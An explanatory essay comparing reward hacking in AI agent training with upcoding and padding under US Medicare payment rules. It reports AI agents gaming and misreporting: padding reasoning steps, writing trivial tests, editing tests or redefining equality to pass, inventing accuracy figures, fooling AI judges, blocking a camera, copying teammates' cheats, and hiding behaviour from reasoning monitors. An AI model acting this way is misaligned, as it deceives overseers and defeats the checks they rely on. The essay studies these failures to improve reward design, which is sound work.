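Suppose an agent first writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them. Thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9 points for being valid. The code then earns 0.6 points on thorough tests and 1.0 on trivial ones. Ordinary training credits thorough tests with 1.5 points and trivial tests with 1.9, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, both get 0.9, so a little extra approval for thoroughness is enough for the agent to learn to write thorough tests.

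Farquhar and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with a Gemini model from Google. The ordinary agent learned to write tests that were correct but too simple. The MONA agent scored lower on the tests the agents wrote for themselves but higher on a hidden set of good tests. In a second experiment, an agent reviewed invented loan applications. It learned to use the applicant's nationality, which it was supposed to ignore, under ordinary training but not under MONA. In general, training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to hide unwanted behavior instead of giving it up.

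The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that took enough future steps into account learned to block the camera with one box so it could push both boxes in. The fully myopic agent pushed in one box, as intended.

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results that a fixed copy of the model achieved by finishing the task, the loan agent went back to using nationality. By the same logic, a developer who scores each step by restarting the agent from that point and measuring its success rate gives up most of the protection. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that returns the answers the tests expect, and it rules out good strategies that the overseer does not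 understand. Farquhar and colleagues proposed it for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, agrees that this approach solves the narrow problem of rewarding an agent for schemes that play out in the real world, but doubts that it achieves much more. A capable agent needs expectations about the future to predict what an auditor will approve, and it may come to care about that future for its own sake. Training would not correct this as long as the agent's long-term aims also helped it pass the next audit.

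Byrnes also expects agents trained this way to perform much worse. Such an agent chooses each step only by how it would look to an auditor, not by whether it helps the project succeed. For example, an agent designing an airplane might propose emailing a bolt supplier about the temperature used to temper the steel. An auditor who has not followed the whole design cannot tell this question from many others that sound just as sensible. OpenAI's negative alignment tax does not contradict this, because a labeler can check a line of algebra without spending months on the project. Byrnes grants that current systems may perform just as well or better with this training, and worries that these objections may have good answers.

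If auditors score what the agent writes, Byrnes expects its explanations to grow steadily more elaborate. American doctors' notes grew for a related reason.

### Padded notes and padded doses

Medicare and most other US insurers pay more for office visits billed at a higher level. Until 2021, the level depended partly on how much the doctor wrote down about the patient's history and physical examination, measured by counts such as the number of body systems the doctor had asked about. A doctor treating a sore knee could support a higher fee by recording normal findings for the heart, lungs and skin, and electronic templates could fill these in with a click. The notes became longer and harder for the next doctor to use.

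In January 2021 Medicare adopted new rules for office visits, drawn up with the American Medical Association, which maintains the billing codes. Doctors now choose the billing level by the complexity of their medical decisions or the total time they spend on the patient that day. They still record whatever history and examination the case requires, but the amount no longer affects the fee. This removed the financial reason to pad those records, but doctors still have an incentive to exaggerate the time or complexity, since they report both themselves.

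Doctors could pad visit notes without doing anything more to the patient, but with Epogen, the anemia drug discussed earlier, dialysis clinics padded the treatment itself. Epogen use fell after January 2011, when Medicare stopped paying clinics for each dose and began making one payment per session that covered the dialysis, the injected drugs and related laboratory tests.

Some of the decline would probably have happened under the old fees, because large trials had linked aggressive use of such drugs to strokes and other harm, and in June 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration advised doctors to use lower doses. The new payment also left a larger unit, the session, open to padding, because clinics still earn more by providing more sessions. Medicare limits this by normally covering three sessions a week.

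An AI developer can stop rewarding a step that agents overuse, as Medicare did with the drug, or limit how many times the step earns reward, as Medicare does with sessions. As the example of visit notes suggests, the developer could also check whether a reviewer is rewarding the work or only the agent's account of it.

### How summed step scores reward padding

Process reward models have led to padding more extreme than anything in a doctor's notes. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with two rewards added together. It earned 5 points for a correct answer, plus the sum of its step scores, each between 0 and 1. The padding arises as follows:

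1. Every step score is zero or more, so an extra step never lowers the total.
2. The process reward model asks whether a step is correct, and a needless or repeated step can be perfectly correct.
3. Attempts with more steps therefore tend to score above average, and training makes such attempts more common.
4. There is no limit to the number of steps, so the step scores eventually outweigh the 5 points for a correct answer.

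For example, five good steps at 0.9 and a correct answer earn 9.5 points, while a hundred worthless steps at 0.2 earn 20 points with no answer. Gao and colleagues print one attempt in which the model was asked for the tenth term of a sequence. It began with vague headings such as "Understand pattern," which scored 0.98, then added steps of a single word or emoji, for a total of 146 points. Accuracy fell from 24.9 percent before training to 11.2 percent. When the model was rewarded only for correct answers, accuracy rose to 30.6 percent.

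Lightman and colleagues had met a mild form of the problem without training anything. At first, their labelers built solutions one step at a time from options the model offered. The solutions often got stuck in endless "neutral" steps, which were reasonable but made little progress. Counting neutral steps as good or bad made little difference when the task was to choose among finished solutions, with success rates of 78.2 and 77.4 percent respectively. Under a summed reward, that choice would determine whether padding increases the total reward.

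The effect of padding depends largely on how a developer combines the step scores. The table shows an attempt with three steps scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, then adds a fourth that contributes nothing.

| Way of combining scores | Three steps | Plus a needless step scored 0.9 | Plus a nonsense step scored 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.40 | 3.30 | 2.60 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Product | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
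| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Summing the step scores rewards adding either nonsense or easy, correct steps. Averaging them penalizes nonsense but still rewards easy, correct steps that raise the average. This may explain why the number of steps climbed steadily in *ScalePRM* (2025) when the average step score made up 40 percent of the reward. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, slightly favors shorter solutions. This difference helps explain why process reward models can choose well among solutions but still ruin a model trained on the sum of their scores.

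Gao and colleagues tested two fixes. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a step scored 0.9 earns nothing and a step scored 0.2 loses 0.3 points, so the agent can lose points for bad steps but can't earn any for good ones. The second, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, and leaves the final step to the answer check. If the steps before the final one score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, they earn 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The later scores cancel, much as they do in potential-based rewards, so the total equals the first step's score, here 0.9, however many steps follow.

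With both repairs, padding no longer raised the reward, and accuracy reached 31.4 percent. That was less than one percentage point higher than with rewards for correct answers alone, so the step scores added little in this experiment.

### Counting only the worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replace the sum of the step scores with the minimum. They trained a process reward model on the labels that Lightman and colleagues had published, and gave wrong steps negative scores. When they used the usual sum of these scores to train a second model, training collapsed after 25 rounds. The second model learned to discuss how to approach a problem without trying to solve it, because its opening remarks scored well while its attempts at a solution contained errors and scored badly.

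Under the minimum rule, the value of a step is the lowest score from that step to the end of the attempt. Steps after the worst one get no credit at all. To apply the rule with standard software, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score r by a weight that is large for low scores:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ / T) / [exp(−r₁ / T) + … + exp(−rₙ / T)]

T is small (0.1 in their experiments). For steps scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the last step receives more than 99 percent of the weight, and the weighted scores total about 0.20. Adding another correct step cannot raise this total, so the agent has to improve its worst step to increase its reward.

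In the main experiment, a model trained this way on step scores alone averaged 49.3 percent on five mathematics tests, against 48.3 percent for one trained on final answers. On one of these tests, methods that used step scores reached the same accuracy in about 30 percent of the training time. A third model, trained on step scores for every problem and correct answers for a tenth of them, averaged 53.3 percent, but almost all of its lead came from one competition exam. On the other four tests, the three models averaged 45.4, 45.3 and 46.0 percent. The combination also came first with two other starting models, by 2 to 3 points, so it probably helps a little.

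The minimum rule removes the reward for padding but creates an incentive to write too little, because each further step can lower the score. After about 270 rounds, models trained on step scores alone began to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday," or to leave the answer blank. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it reads a solution from the beginning and cannot detect that nothing follows. This happened in every experiment without an answer check, and checking answers for a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent it.

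Cheng and colleagues ran into a related failure when they compared each attempt with the average score per step of other attempts. This unintentionally penalized solutions with many steps, and the model learned to write its whole solution as one very long step. A developer who rewards or penalizes steps also has to control what counts as a step.

### Needless steps on the bug list

Under scheme A in the bug example, each approved step earns 1.2 points and uses up 1, so an honest agent keeps 180 points from its 900 steps. If it adds two needless steps to each of the 100 bugs and the reviewer approves them all, the 200 extra steps earn 240 points and use up 200. The agent then keeps 220 points, 22 percent more than before, without fixing any more bugs.

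A reviewer can prevent this without catching every needless step. If the reviewer approves needless steps with probability q, each one adds 1.2 × q − 1 points on average. Padding therefore loses points when q is below 5/6, meaning the reviewer rejects more than one needless step in six. If an approved step added 2 points instead of 1.2, the reviewer would have to reject more than half. If the developer deducts no points for taking a step, padding gains points on average however rarely the reviewer approves it, unless rejected steps lose points.

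Being strict with every step does not work either. If a reviewer rejects one step in six regardless of merit, an honest agent ends up with 900 × 5/6 × 1.2 = 900 points, just enough to break even. The reviewer has to single out needless steps, and reject more of them as the reward gets more generous.

Companies that sell AI services by the token face much the same incentive. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the company that charges for tokens usually also counts them. At $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each cost the customer $10,000. If the answers are a fifth longer than necessary, the customer pays $12,000.

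The company could also reach the higher figure without writing anything more. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, and a customer who sees only the text may not know which split the model produced. Many services also charge for reasoning they don't show the customer. Customers therefore have reason to be wary, though this isn't evidence that any company overcharges. If companies charged per character of visible text, the split would no longer affect the bill, but they would still earn more from longer answers. Buyers of an agent's work can avoid both problems by comparing the cost of finished tasks instead of the price per token.

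### When step scores rise and success does not

The warning sign of padding is a step score that keeps rising while success at the task stalls or falls. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from training language models, describes a run in which the total reward was still climbing at round 1,302 while accuracy fell, so the reward alone would have suggested that training was going well.

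The same pattern appears in quite different tasks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to criticize answers and rewarded when its criticisms resembled those of human reviewers. At first, the reward measured how many of the reviewers' points the model covered, and the model produced far too many criticisms. The researchers then changed the measure so that irrelevant criticisms lowered the score. Late in training, the model began repeating identical criticisms, and its step reward rose while its outcome reward declined, so the researchers told the scoring model to look for repetition first.

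*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that earned step rewards for inspecting the footage and reflecting on its work. After 30 updates, its step reward was still rising but its outcome reward was falling. The agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result. The inspections were useful in moderation, but the agent had used up its limited number of actions on them.

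To see the sign, a developer needs a measure of success that the training reward does not include, such as a set of hidden tests, and has to check that measure often. In one of the runs by Cheng and colleagues, long and repetitive answers began to pass the answer check at round 361, and accuracy had collapsed by round 365. Success can also stall because the remaining tasks are too hard, so the sign does not prove padding. Reading a few of the highest-scoring attempts will usually show the cause.

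For the video agent, the researchers reduced the weight on step rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30, so that these rewards guided only early learning. On three types of task, the agent averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for one trained on outcomes alone. The schedule prevented the decline, but the gain over outcome rewards was small.

*What Broke & Why* recommends paying step rewards only when the final answer is correct. An agent then earns nothing for steps in failed attempts, but it can still pad successful ones. If scheme A paid for steps only when the bug was fixed, an agent that fixed a minor bug in 5 steps would earn 1 point, and one that added two needless steps would earn 1.4. The developer would also need to cap the number of steps that earn reward.

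A developer can also use step scores without rewarding the agent for them. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses them to decide which partly finished attempts get more tries, but rewards only the outcome. A padded step may then waste some computing time, but it doesn't add to the agent's reward.

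## Rewarding whole tasks: misreported cases

A developer can stop rewarding padded steps by rewarding the whole task instead. A flat reward, though, can make hard tasks not worth the effort, as scheme B did with major bugs. The usual remedy is risk adjustment, which bases the reward on the expected difficulty of the case. Medicare's DRG weights do this for hospital stays, and scheme C does it for bugs, with 5 points for a minor one and 25 for a major one. But the hospital or agent that collects the reward is often the one that records how difficult each case is.

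Suppose the agent sorts the bugs itself and reports 10 of the 80 minor ones as major. Each of the 10 earns 25 points instead of 5, so the agent gains 10 × 20 = 200 points while still taking 900 steps and fixing the same 100 bugs. Honest work only breaks even under scheme C, so these 200 points are the agent's entire profit. Once the agent started mislabeling bugs, training would reinforce the habit, because a minor bug nets 20 points when reported as major and 0 when reported correctly.

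Software can assign the label instead, but the agent may still be able to influence it. If the software treats any bug that took more than 15 steps as major, the agent can take 16 steps to fix a minor bug and net 9 points instead of 0. Medicare has a similar problem, because a patient's DRG depends partly on the treatment the hospital chose.

### Re-reading the charts

In 1981, two years before Medicare adopted DRGs, the physician Donald Simborg warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that hospitals would change how they reported their patients in order to earn more. He called this DRG creep.

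Economists looked for misreported cases in the case mix index, which is the average DRG weight of a group of patients. The index should rise only if patients need more care, so any other rise suggests a change in the records. In *The Medicare Case Mix Index Increase*, Carter and Ginsburg (1985) used bills from 1981 and 1984 to explain a rise of 8.4 percent. They attributed 6.2 percentage points to documentation and coding, 2.1 to changes in medical practice, and none to the aging of the patients. Until 1983, the diagnoses on a bill did not affect the payment, so hospitals had little reason to record them fully. Carter and Ginsburg could not yet tell whether the rise was a one-time adjustment or the start of steady inflation.

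*How Much Change in the Case Mix Index is DRG Creep?* (Carter, Newhouse and Relles, 1990) estimated how much of the later growth was real by having a national sample of 7,887 Medicare charts coded again. If the new coders apply one standard throughout, any change in their codes reflects a change in the patients, and the rest of the change in the hospitals' own codes reflects a change in how hospitals record. About two-thirds of the rise between 1986 and 1987 was real. Most of the remaining third came from more complete coding, and some came from changes in the software that assigns the DRGs. Most of the extra $1 billion that Medicare paid was therefore for patients who needed more care.

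In *Has DRG Creep Crept Up?* (1991), the same three researchers found that the index rose by 3.3 percent between 1987 and 1988, which cost Medicare $1.5 billion, and that only half of the rise was real.

Re-reading charts is the most direct method anyone has used on this question. Reviewers can find codes that the chart does not support, but they cannot tell when a doctor wrote the chart with the code in mind. A developer who checks an agent's labels against its log has the same difficulty, since the agent wrote much of the log.

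### Higher prices, same treatment

Medicare normally changes its prices because hospitals' costs have changed, so the effect of the price is hard to isolate. Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, found an exception. According to NBER's summary of the study, *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), 40 percent of DRG codes came in pairs. The top code in a pair covered patients who had complications or were at least 70 years old, and the bottom code covered younger patients without complications. Analysis suggested that patients without complications cost about the same at any age, so in 1988 Medicare dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices. Prices rose by 11 percent on average for the top codes and fell by 6 percent for the bottom codes.

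Even modest changes like these can considerably widen the gap in payment between two codes. If a pair had paid $5,000 with a complication and $3,500 without one, it would now pay $5,550 and $3,290. The reward for recording a complication would rise by about half, from $1,500 to $2,260.

Hospitals moved patients into the codes whose prices had risen and collected an extra $330 million to $425 million a year. They did this most where the price gap between codes had widened most, and for-profit hospitals responded most strongly. Yet Dafny found little sign that hospitals admitted more patients with the better-paid diagnoses. With the important exception of elective diagnoses, they also generally did not treat those patients more intensively, as measured by costs, length of stay, operations and days in intensive care. Hospitals spent the extra money on patients of all kinds.

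Treatment did not change to match, which suggests that the records changed more than the patients did. The new entries were not necessarily false. Before 1988, a 75-year-old qualified for the top code by age alone, so nobody needed to record that patient's complications. Afterwards, the hospital lost money if it left them out.

This result suggests that when the gap between two rewards widens, labels are likely to change before treatment does, because relabelling a case takes less effort than treating it differently. If a developer raises the reward for major bugs and the agent reports more of them, the developer should check whether the agent's work on those bugs has also changed.

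A much larger study covers the present version of the DRG system, in which most diagnoses have two or three levels of severity. Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024), in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, examined 37.9 million hospital stays in five states. They proceeded as follows:

1. For each diagnosis, they estimated how the chance of a top-severity code in 2011 depended on the patient's age, sex, race, insurer, earlier illnesses and length of stay, and on the hospital.
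2. They applied the 2011 pattern to the patients of later years, which gave the number of top-severity stays to expect if coding had not changed. For the last years they used 2016 as the starting point, because hospitals had switched to a new set of diagnosis codes.
3. They subtracted this prediction from the number that hospitals reported.

Top-severity stays rose 41 percent between 2011 and 2019, from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 people. The predicted rise was 13 percent, to 19.4. The average stay remained at about 4.9 days throughout. Crespin and colleagues linked the increase beyond the prediction to $14.6 billion in payments in 2019, including $4.6 billion from Medicare.

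They call their estimate an upper bound because patients may have become sicker in ways that billing data do not capture. However, the measure of earlier illnesses also comes from recorded diagnoses. If hospitals recorded those more fully too, the prediction of 13 percent is too high and the unexplained part is too small.

The word "upcoding" in the title also has a broader meaning than elsewhere in this comparison, because it includes accurate coding that is merely more complete. For example, one code for a specific type of acute heart failure rose from 2.7 percent of heart failure patients' stays in 2016 to 20.6 percent in 2019. Federal guidance in 2017 had told hospitals how to use such codes. Crespin and colleagues cite another study that put the fraudulent upcoding found by Medicare's error testing at about $650 million a year, roughly a seventh of Medicare's $4.6 billion. Outright fraud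 is therefore probably the smaller part, although the two figures do not measure quite the same thing.

There is little evidence from other countries. *Diagnosis-Related Group Payment Systems and Hospital Efficiency, Quality, and Coding Behavior* (Mahgoub, Aljaber and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research published since 2010 and included six studies, from Germany, the United States, England and China. Only the study by Crespin and colleagues estimated the growth of upcoding.

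### When an honest record costs money

A hospital may leave a real complication off the bill because documenting it is too much trouble. The doctor has to describe the condition precisely, and a coder has to find support for it in the chart. If this work becomes easier, hospitals will record more complications without becoming less honest.

Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2016), in *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, tested this explanation using a reform from late 2007. Before the reform, a chronic disease was usually enough to put a patient in a higher-paying group. Afterwards, the hospital generally had to document a new acute illness or an acute phase of the chronic one. Among patients in 2006, 77.7 percent had a qualifying condition under the old rules, but only 40.3 percent would have had one under the new rules.

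Electronic records eased the documentation that the new rules had made harder. Hospitals that already had them increased their use of the higher-paying codes by 2.0 percentage points relative to hospitals that did not. The increase occurred only among patients who did not have surgery, which is consistent with easier documentation being the cause, because surgeons use these record systems less.

Easier documentation also makes false entries easier, so it would not by itself show that the hospitals reported honestly. A second reform provides better evidence. In late 2008 Medicare began to penalize hospitals for certain preventable complications, such as a urinary infection from a catheter inserted during the stay. Hospitals with electronic records then reported more of these complications, although each report could reduce their payment. A hospital that used its records only to raise revenue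 would have left out such reports. Fear of an audit may have encouraged some of this honesty.

Money also mattered before the 2007 reform, when hospitals used the higher-paying codes more if the extra payment was larger. This pattern disappeared afterwards. Gowrisankaran and colleagues conclude that the cost of coding explains more than upcoding does in the later period. Their data end in 2009, but the same mechanism could account for part of the growth that Crespin and colleagues found, since the share of hospitals with certified electronic records rose from 28 to 96 percent between 2011 and 2019.

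An agent could show the same pattern. Suppose it needs 3 steps to document that a bug is major, by tracing which other parts of the program the bug affects. Under scheme B those steps lower the reward by 3 points and add nothing to it, so the agent leaves them out. Under scheme C they raise the reward by 20 points. The number of major bugs in the agent's reports would then rise even if every new label were true.

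### Medicare Advantage

Medicare's most expensive coding problem involves insurers. Under Medicare Advantage, which covered 55 percent of eligible patients in 2025, the government pays a private insurer a fixed sum for each member, multiplied by a risk score that rises with the illnesses the insurer reports.

KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), an explainer from a health policy organization, uses the example of a hypothetical 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. His Medicare Advantage plan receives $12,000 a year for an average member and $10,943 for him. The insurer then searches his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity. The extra diagnosis raises the payment for him by 18 percent, to $12,911, whether or not anyone treats him for obesity.

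MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) projects that members' risk scores in 2026 will be about 10 percent higher than those of similar patients in traditional Medicare. Medicare must by law cut all the scores by at least 5.9 percent, and has never cut them by more. The cut leaves the scores about 4 percent higher (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04), which MedPAC expects to cost $22 billion. Most of the rest of the $76 billion that Medicare will overspend on these plans comes from the kind of patients who join them rather than from coding.

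Insurers have campaigned against these estimates, and the USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute, has defended them. A separate analysis by CMS staff gives the estimates some support, finding that coding would have inflated scores by 1.5 to 2 percent in 2022 under the current risk model. KFF considers this consistent with 4 percent in 2026, because the effect tends to grow every year.

MedPAC lists both fuller recording and fraud among the causes and says the available data often cannot distinguish them. But even accurate recording can cause overpayment. Medicare uses data on patients in traditional Medicare to calculate how much each diagnosis should add to an insurer's payment. Doctors in traditional Medicare have less reason to list every illness, so their patients with a recorded diagnosis are probably the more serious cases. An insurer that also records all the mild cases is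 paid for each as if it were serious.

The same thing could happen to a developer who sets scheme C's rewards from old reports in which busy programmers marked only the worst bugs as major. Those bugs took 25 steps on average. If a more thorough agent finds 10 further bugs that meet the written definition of major but take 15 steps each, it gains 10 points on each without mislabeling any. The developer would have to recalculate the reward from the agent's own cases.

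A uniform cut like Medicare's is simpler, but it has the same drawback as the one proposed for nursing homes. MedPAC found that 16 percent of members were in plans whose extra coding in 2024 was smaller than the cut, while eight insurers coded more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare. In the bug example, the agent that relabels 10 bugs raises the total reward from 900 to 1,100 points. If the developer cuts every reward by about 18 percent, the total returns to 900. But an agent that labels honestly earns only 736 points for its 900 steps, and each false label still gains about 16 points.

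Medicare has also tried to limit which diagnoses raise payments. The risk model that it phased in between 2024 and 2026 reduced or removed the effect of some illnesses that insurers recorded unusually often. According to Arnold Ventures (2026), a foundation that cites MedPAC, about half of the extra coding comes from insurers' searches of old records and from their health questionnaires. From 2027, a diagnosis that an insurer finds by searching records will count only if the insurer links it to a visit. CMS expects this to reduce payments by 1.5 percent. KFF points out that only a third of the diagnoses added this way in 2022 lacked such a link, and that insurers may try harder to supply one.

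Under a comparable rule, an agent's claim that a bug was hard to fix would count only if the agent pointed to something it had to do while fixing the bug. The agent could still do unnecessary work to justify the claim.

### Software that writes the record

AI tools now make recording much less work. AI scribes listen to a doctor's visit and draft the note, and other programs suggest billing codes. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of clinicians who use AI for documentation or coding rose from 21 to 28 percent, according to an American Medical Association survey cited by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

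Insurers blame these tools for higher bills. Blue Health Intelligence, a data company affiliated with Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, estimates about $2.3 billion in extra spending, according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*. TAHP, an association of Texas insurers, says the number of new mothers diagnosed with anemia rose by 37 percent between 2022 and 2025, while the number who received treatment did not increase. At the hospital system with the steepest rise, an audit found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases met the clinical criteria (Fortune, 2026).

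Hospitals reject this reading. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the claims unsubstantiated and points to an aging population. An analyst at HFMA said the insurers' study seems to confuse better documentation with aggressive coding. The analytics company Trilliant Health found that coding of outpatient visits became more intense after hospitals adopted AI scribes. According to HLTH (2026), a health industry site, Trilliant still considers better documentation a likelier cause than fraud, because a tool that records the whole conversation catches things a tired doctor leaves out.

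The audit is the strongest evidence on the insurers' side because the auditors compared the codes with the patients' condition. But it covers only one code at one hospital system, which they picked for its steep rise, and it does not show that AI caused the false entries. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health plan to measure whether scribes change the number of diagnoses and the level of visits that doctors bill.

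### Agents that falsify the result

Upcoding misstates how difficult a case was. An agent that earns an outcome-level reward can also falsify the result. Medicare's DRG payment does not depend on recovery, so it gives hospitals little reason to falsify the result. The table separates the two kinds of misreporting and gives an invented health care counterpart for each.

| What the agent does | What it misreports | Counterpart in health care |
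|---|---|---|
| Labels a minor bug as major | Difficulty | A hospital records a complication that the patient did not have |
| Reports a fix that it never made | Result | A clinic bills for a test that it never ran |
| Writes tests that almost any code would pass | Result | A surgeon paid for success is the only judge of it |
| Edits the tests or logs that the grader reads | Result | A clinic changes a patient's chart before an inspection |
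| Counts a customer who gave up as helped | Result | A clinic counts patients who stopped coming as cured |

An agent gains the most from reporting false results on hard tasks. Under scheme C, if it can fake any fix in a single step, it keeps 4 points on a minor bug and 24 on a major one. In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent learned through training to produce false results by writing tests that were too easy. Most other evidence comes from models that had already been trained and were not rewarded for cheating during the experiment, so it shows what habits they bring to a task but not how a particular reward would change them.

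Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured cheating by giving agents tasks that they could not complete honestly. They changed the tests to contradict the written instructions, so that a test might require the answer 3 where the instructions implied 2. They told the agents to follow the instructions and not to change the tests, so any agent that passed had cheated. When one required value was wrong, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of tasks taken from real software projects but 2.9 percent of short programming puzzles. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the required answer, or redefined "equal" so that every comparison succeeded.

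On puzzles with two contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate ranged from 92 percent to 1 percent depending on how the task was worded. It was lowest when the prompt told GPT-5 to stop and explain any flawed test. On the software projects, Zhong and colleagues also let agents end a task by flagging it for a human. This cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49 to 12 percent, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also worsened results on ordinary tasks.

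If a reward counts only passed tests, an agent has no honest way to earn it on an impossible task. The developer could give some points for a justified report that the task cannot be done, but would need to check those reports too, since an agent might use them to avoid difficult work.

Agents also copy false results from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on puzzles from *ImpossibleBench*. Most of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's code, where software marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

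Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer judging the code rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that even a rejected one shows them how to pass the test. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

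In most of these experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and no correct program could pass the tests. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

Thaman (2026) studied that situation in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. Thirteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, did multi-step jobs such as cleaning data or speeding up a program. Each job had an honest solution but left some shortcuts open. One job was to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and noticed that the script never opened the trained model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero then submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

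R1-Zero used exploits in 13.9 percent of its runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used none. The count includes runs in which the agent copied a correct answer from a file it was not meant to use, which is improper but does not falsify the result. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's original training but had much less reinforcement learning afterwards, used exploits in 0.6 percent of its runs. The two models also differ in other parts of their later training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reward.

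Thaman also made harder versions of the jobs, in which a typical honest solution took 23 actions instead of 12 and the shortcuts stayed the same. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, and o3's went from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. This fits the bug list example, where a false report saves more steps on a major bug. When Thaman moved the grader's files out of the agents' reach and made its checks stricter, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the agents still completed almost as many jobs.

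*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates with a different kind of shortcut. Seven agents built programs to predict numbers or categories from data. In one task, the same users appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a user's earlier values instead of learning a general pattern. Doing so raised the public score but was useless for new users. AI judges classified 57.1 percent of all runs as reward hacking.

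Prasad and colleagues had told the agents to raise the public score, so arguably many of them did what they were asked. But in half of the runs the instructions also forbade such shortcuts, and the rate in those runs was only 6.2 percentage points lower, at 54 percent. The gap between these rates and Thaman's shows how much any figure for cheating depends on the task and on what the researchers count as cheating.

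During training, agents can also learn to trick the grader. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to insert complicated code into its output, which led an AI judge to pass failed work. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploiting a judge's weaknesses in this way from changing the tests, logs or tools through which the judge observes the work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and the evaluator METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

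All of these cases involve the result or how it is judged. None of the experiments tested whether agents exaggerate difficulty when their reward depends on the difficulty they report, so the prediction that scheme C would lead to upcoding rests on the hospital evidence and on how training works. A developer could test it by training two copies of an agent on the same bugs, one under scheme B and one under scheme C. The label doesn't affect the reward under B, so that copy's reports would serve as a baseline, much as hospitals' diagnosis lists did for nursing homes. The planted bugs suggested earlier would show whether the extra labels were true.

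### Who decides that a conversation is resolved

Some companies charge for their AI support agents per resolved conversation. The contract then has to define "resolved," and the seller's own software often counts the resolutions.

Suppose a seller charges $1 for each conversation its agent resolves, and the agent handles 10,000 conversations in a month. In 5,000 of them the customer confirms that the problem is solved, in 3,000 the customer asks for a person, and in 2,000 the customer stops replying. The buyer pays $7,000 if silence counts as success and $5,000 if it doesn't. Some of the silent customers got what they needed and some gave up, so a seller that counts all 2,000 conversations as resolved misreports some of them, perhaps unintentionally.

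The definition also affects how the agent behaves. If the seller trains it on the same count, the agent may learn to do whatever makes customers stop replying, such as giving long answers or hiding the option to reach a person. It may also learn to split one problem into two conversations. A higher price for complex problems would add a reason to overstate difficulty, so the buyer would face both kinds of misreporting.

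Letting the buyer decide would only reverse the incentive, because the buyer saves $1 each time it denies that a problem was solved. Both sides could instead agree on a test that neither controls, such as whether the customer gets in touch about the same problem within seven days. If 800 of the 2,000 silent customers do, the bill is $6,200. Customers who gave up for good would still count as resolved, so the buyer might also call a random sample of those who never came back. If a quarter of the sample say they got no help, a fair bill would leave out a quarter of the remaining 1,200 customers and come to $5,900.

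## Rewarding whole tasks: picking the easy cases

An agent that reports every case honestly can still increase its reward by choosing which ones to finish. Under scheme B in the bug example, the agent ends up with 0 points if it fixes all 100 bugs and 320 points if it fixes only the 80 minor ones.

When a payment scheme is voluntary, hospitals can choose to join only if its prices suit them. Once in a scheme, they can take the patients who are cheaper to treat and avoid the rest. Medicare's scheme for hip and knee replacements provides evidence on both kinds of selection, because it began as a compulsory randomized trial and later became voluntary for many of the hospitals.

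### One price for a new joint

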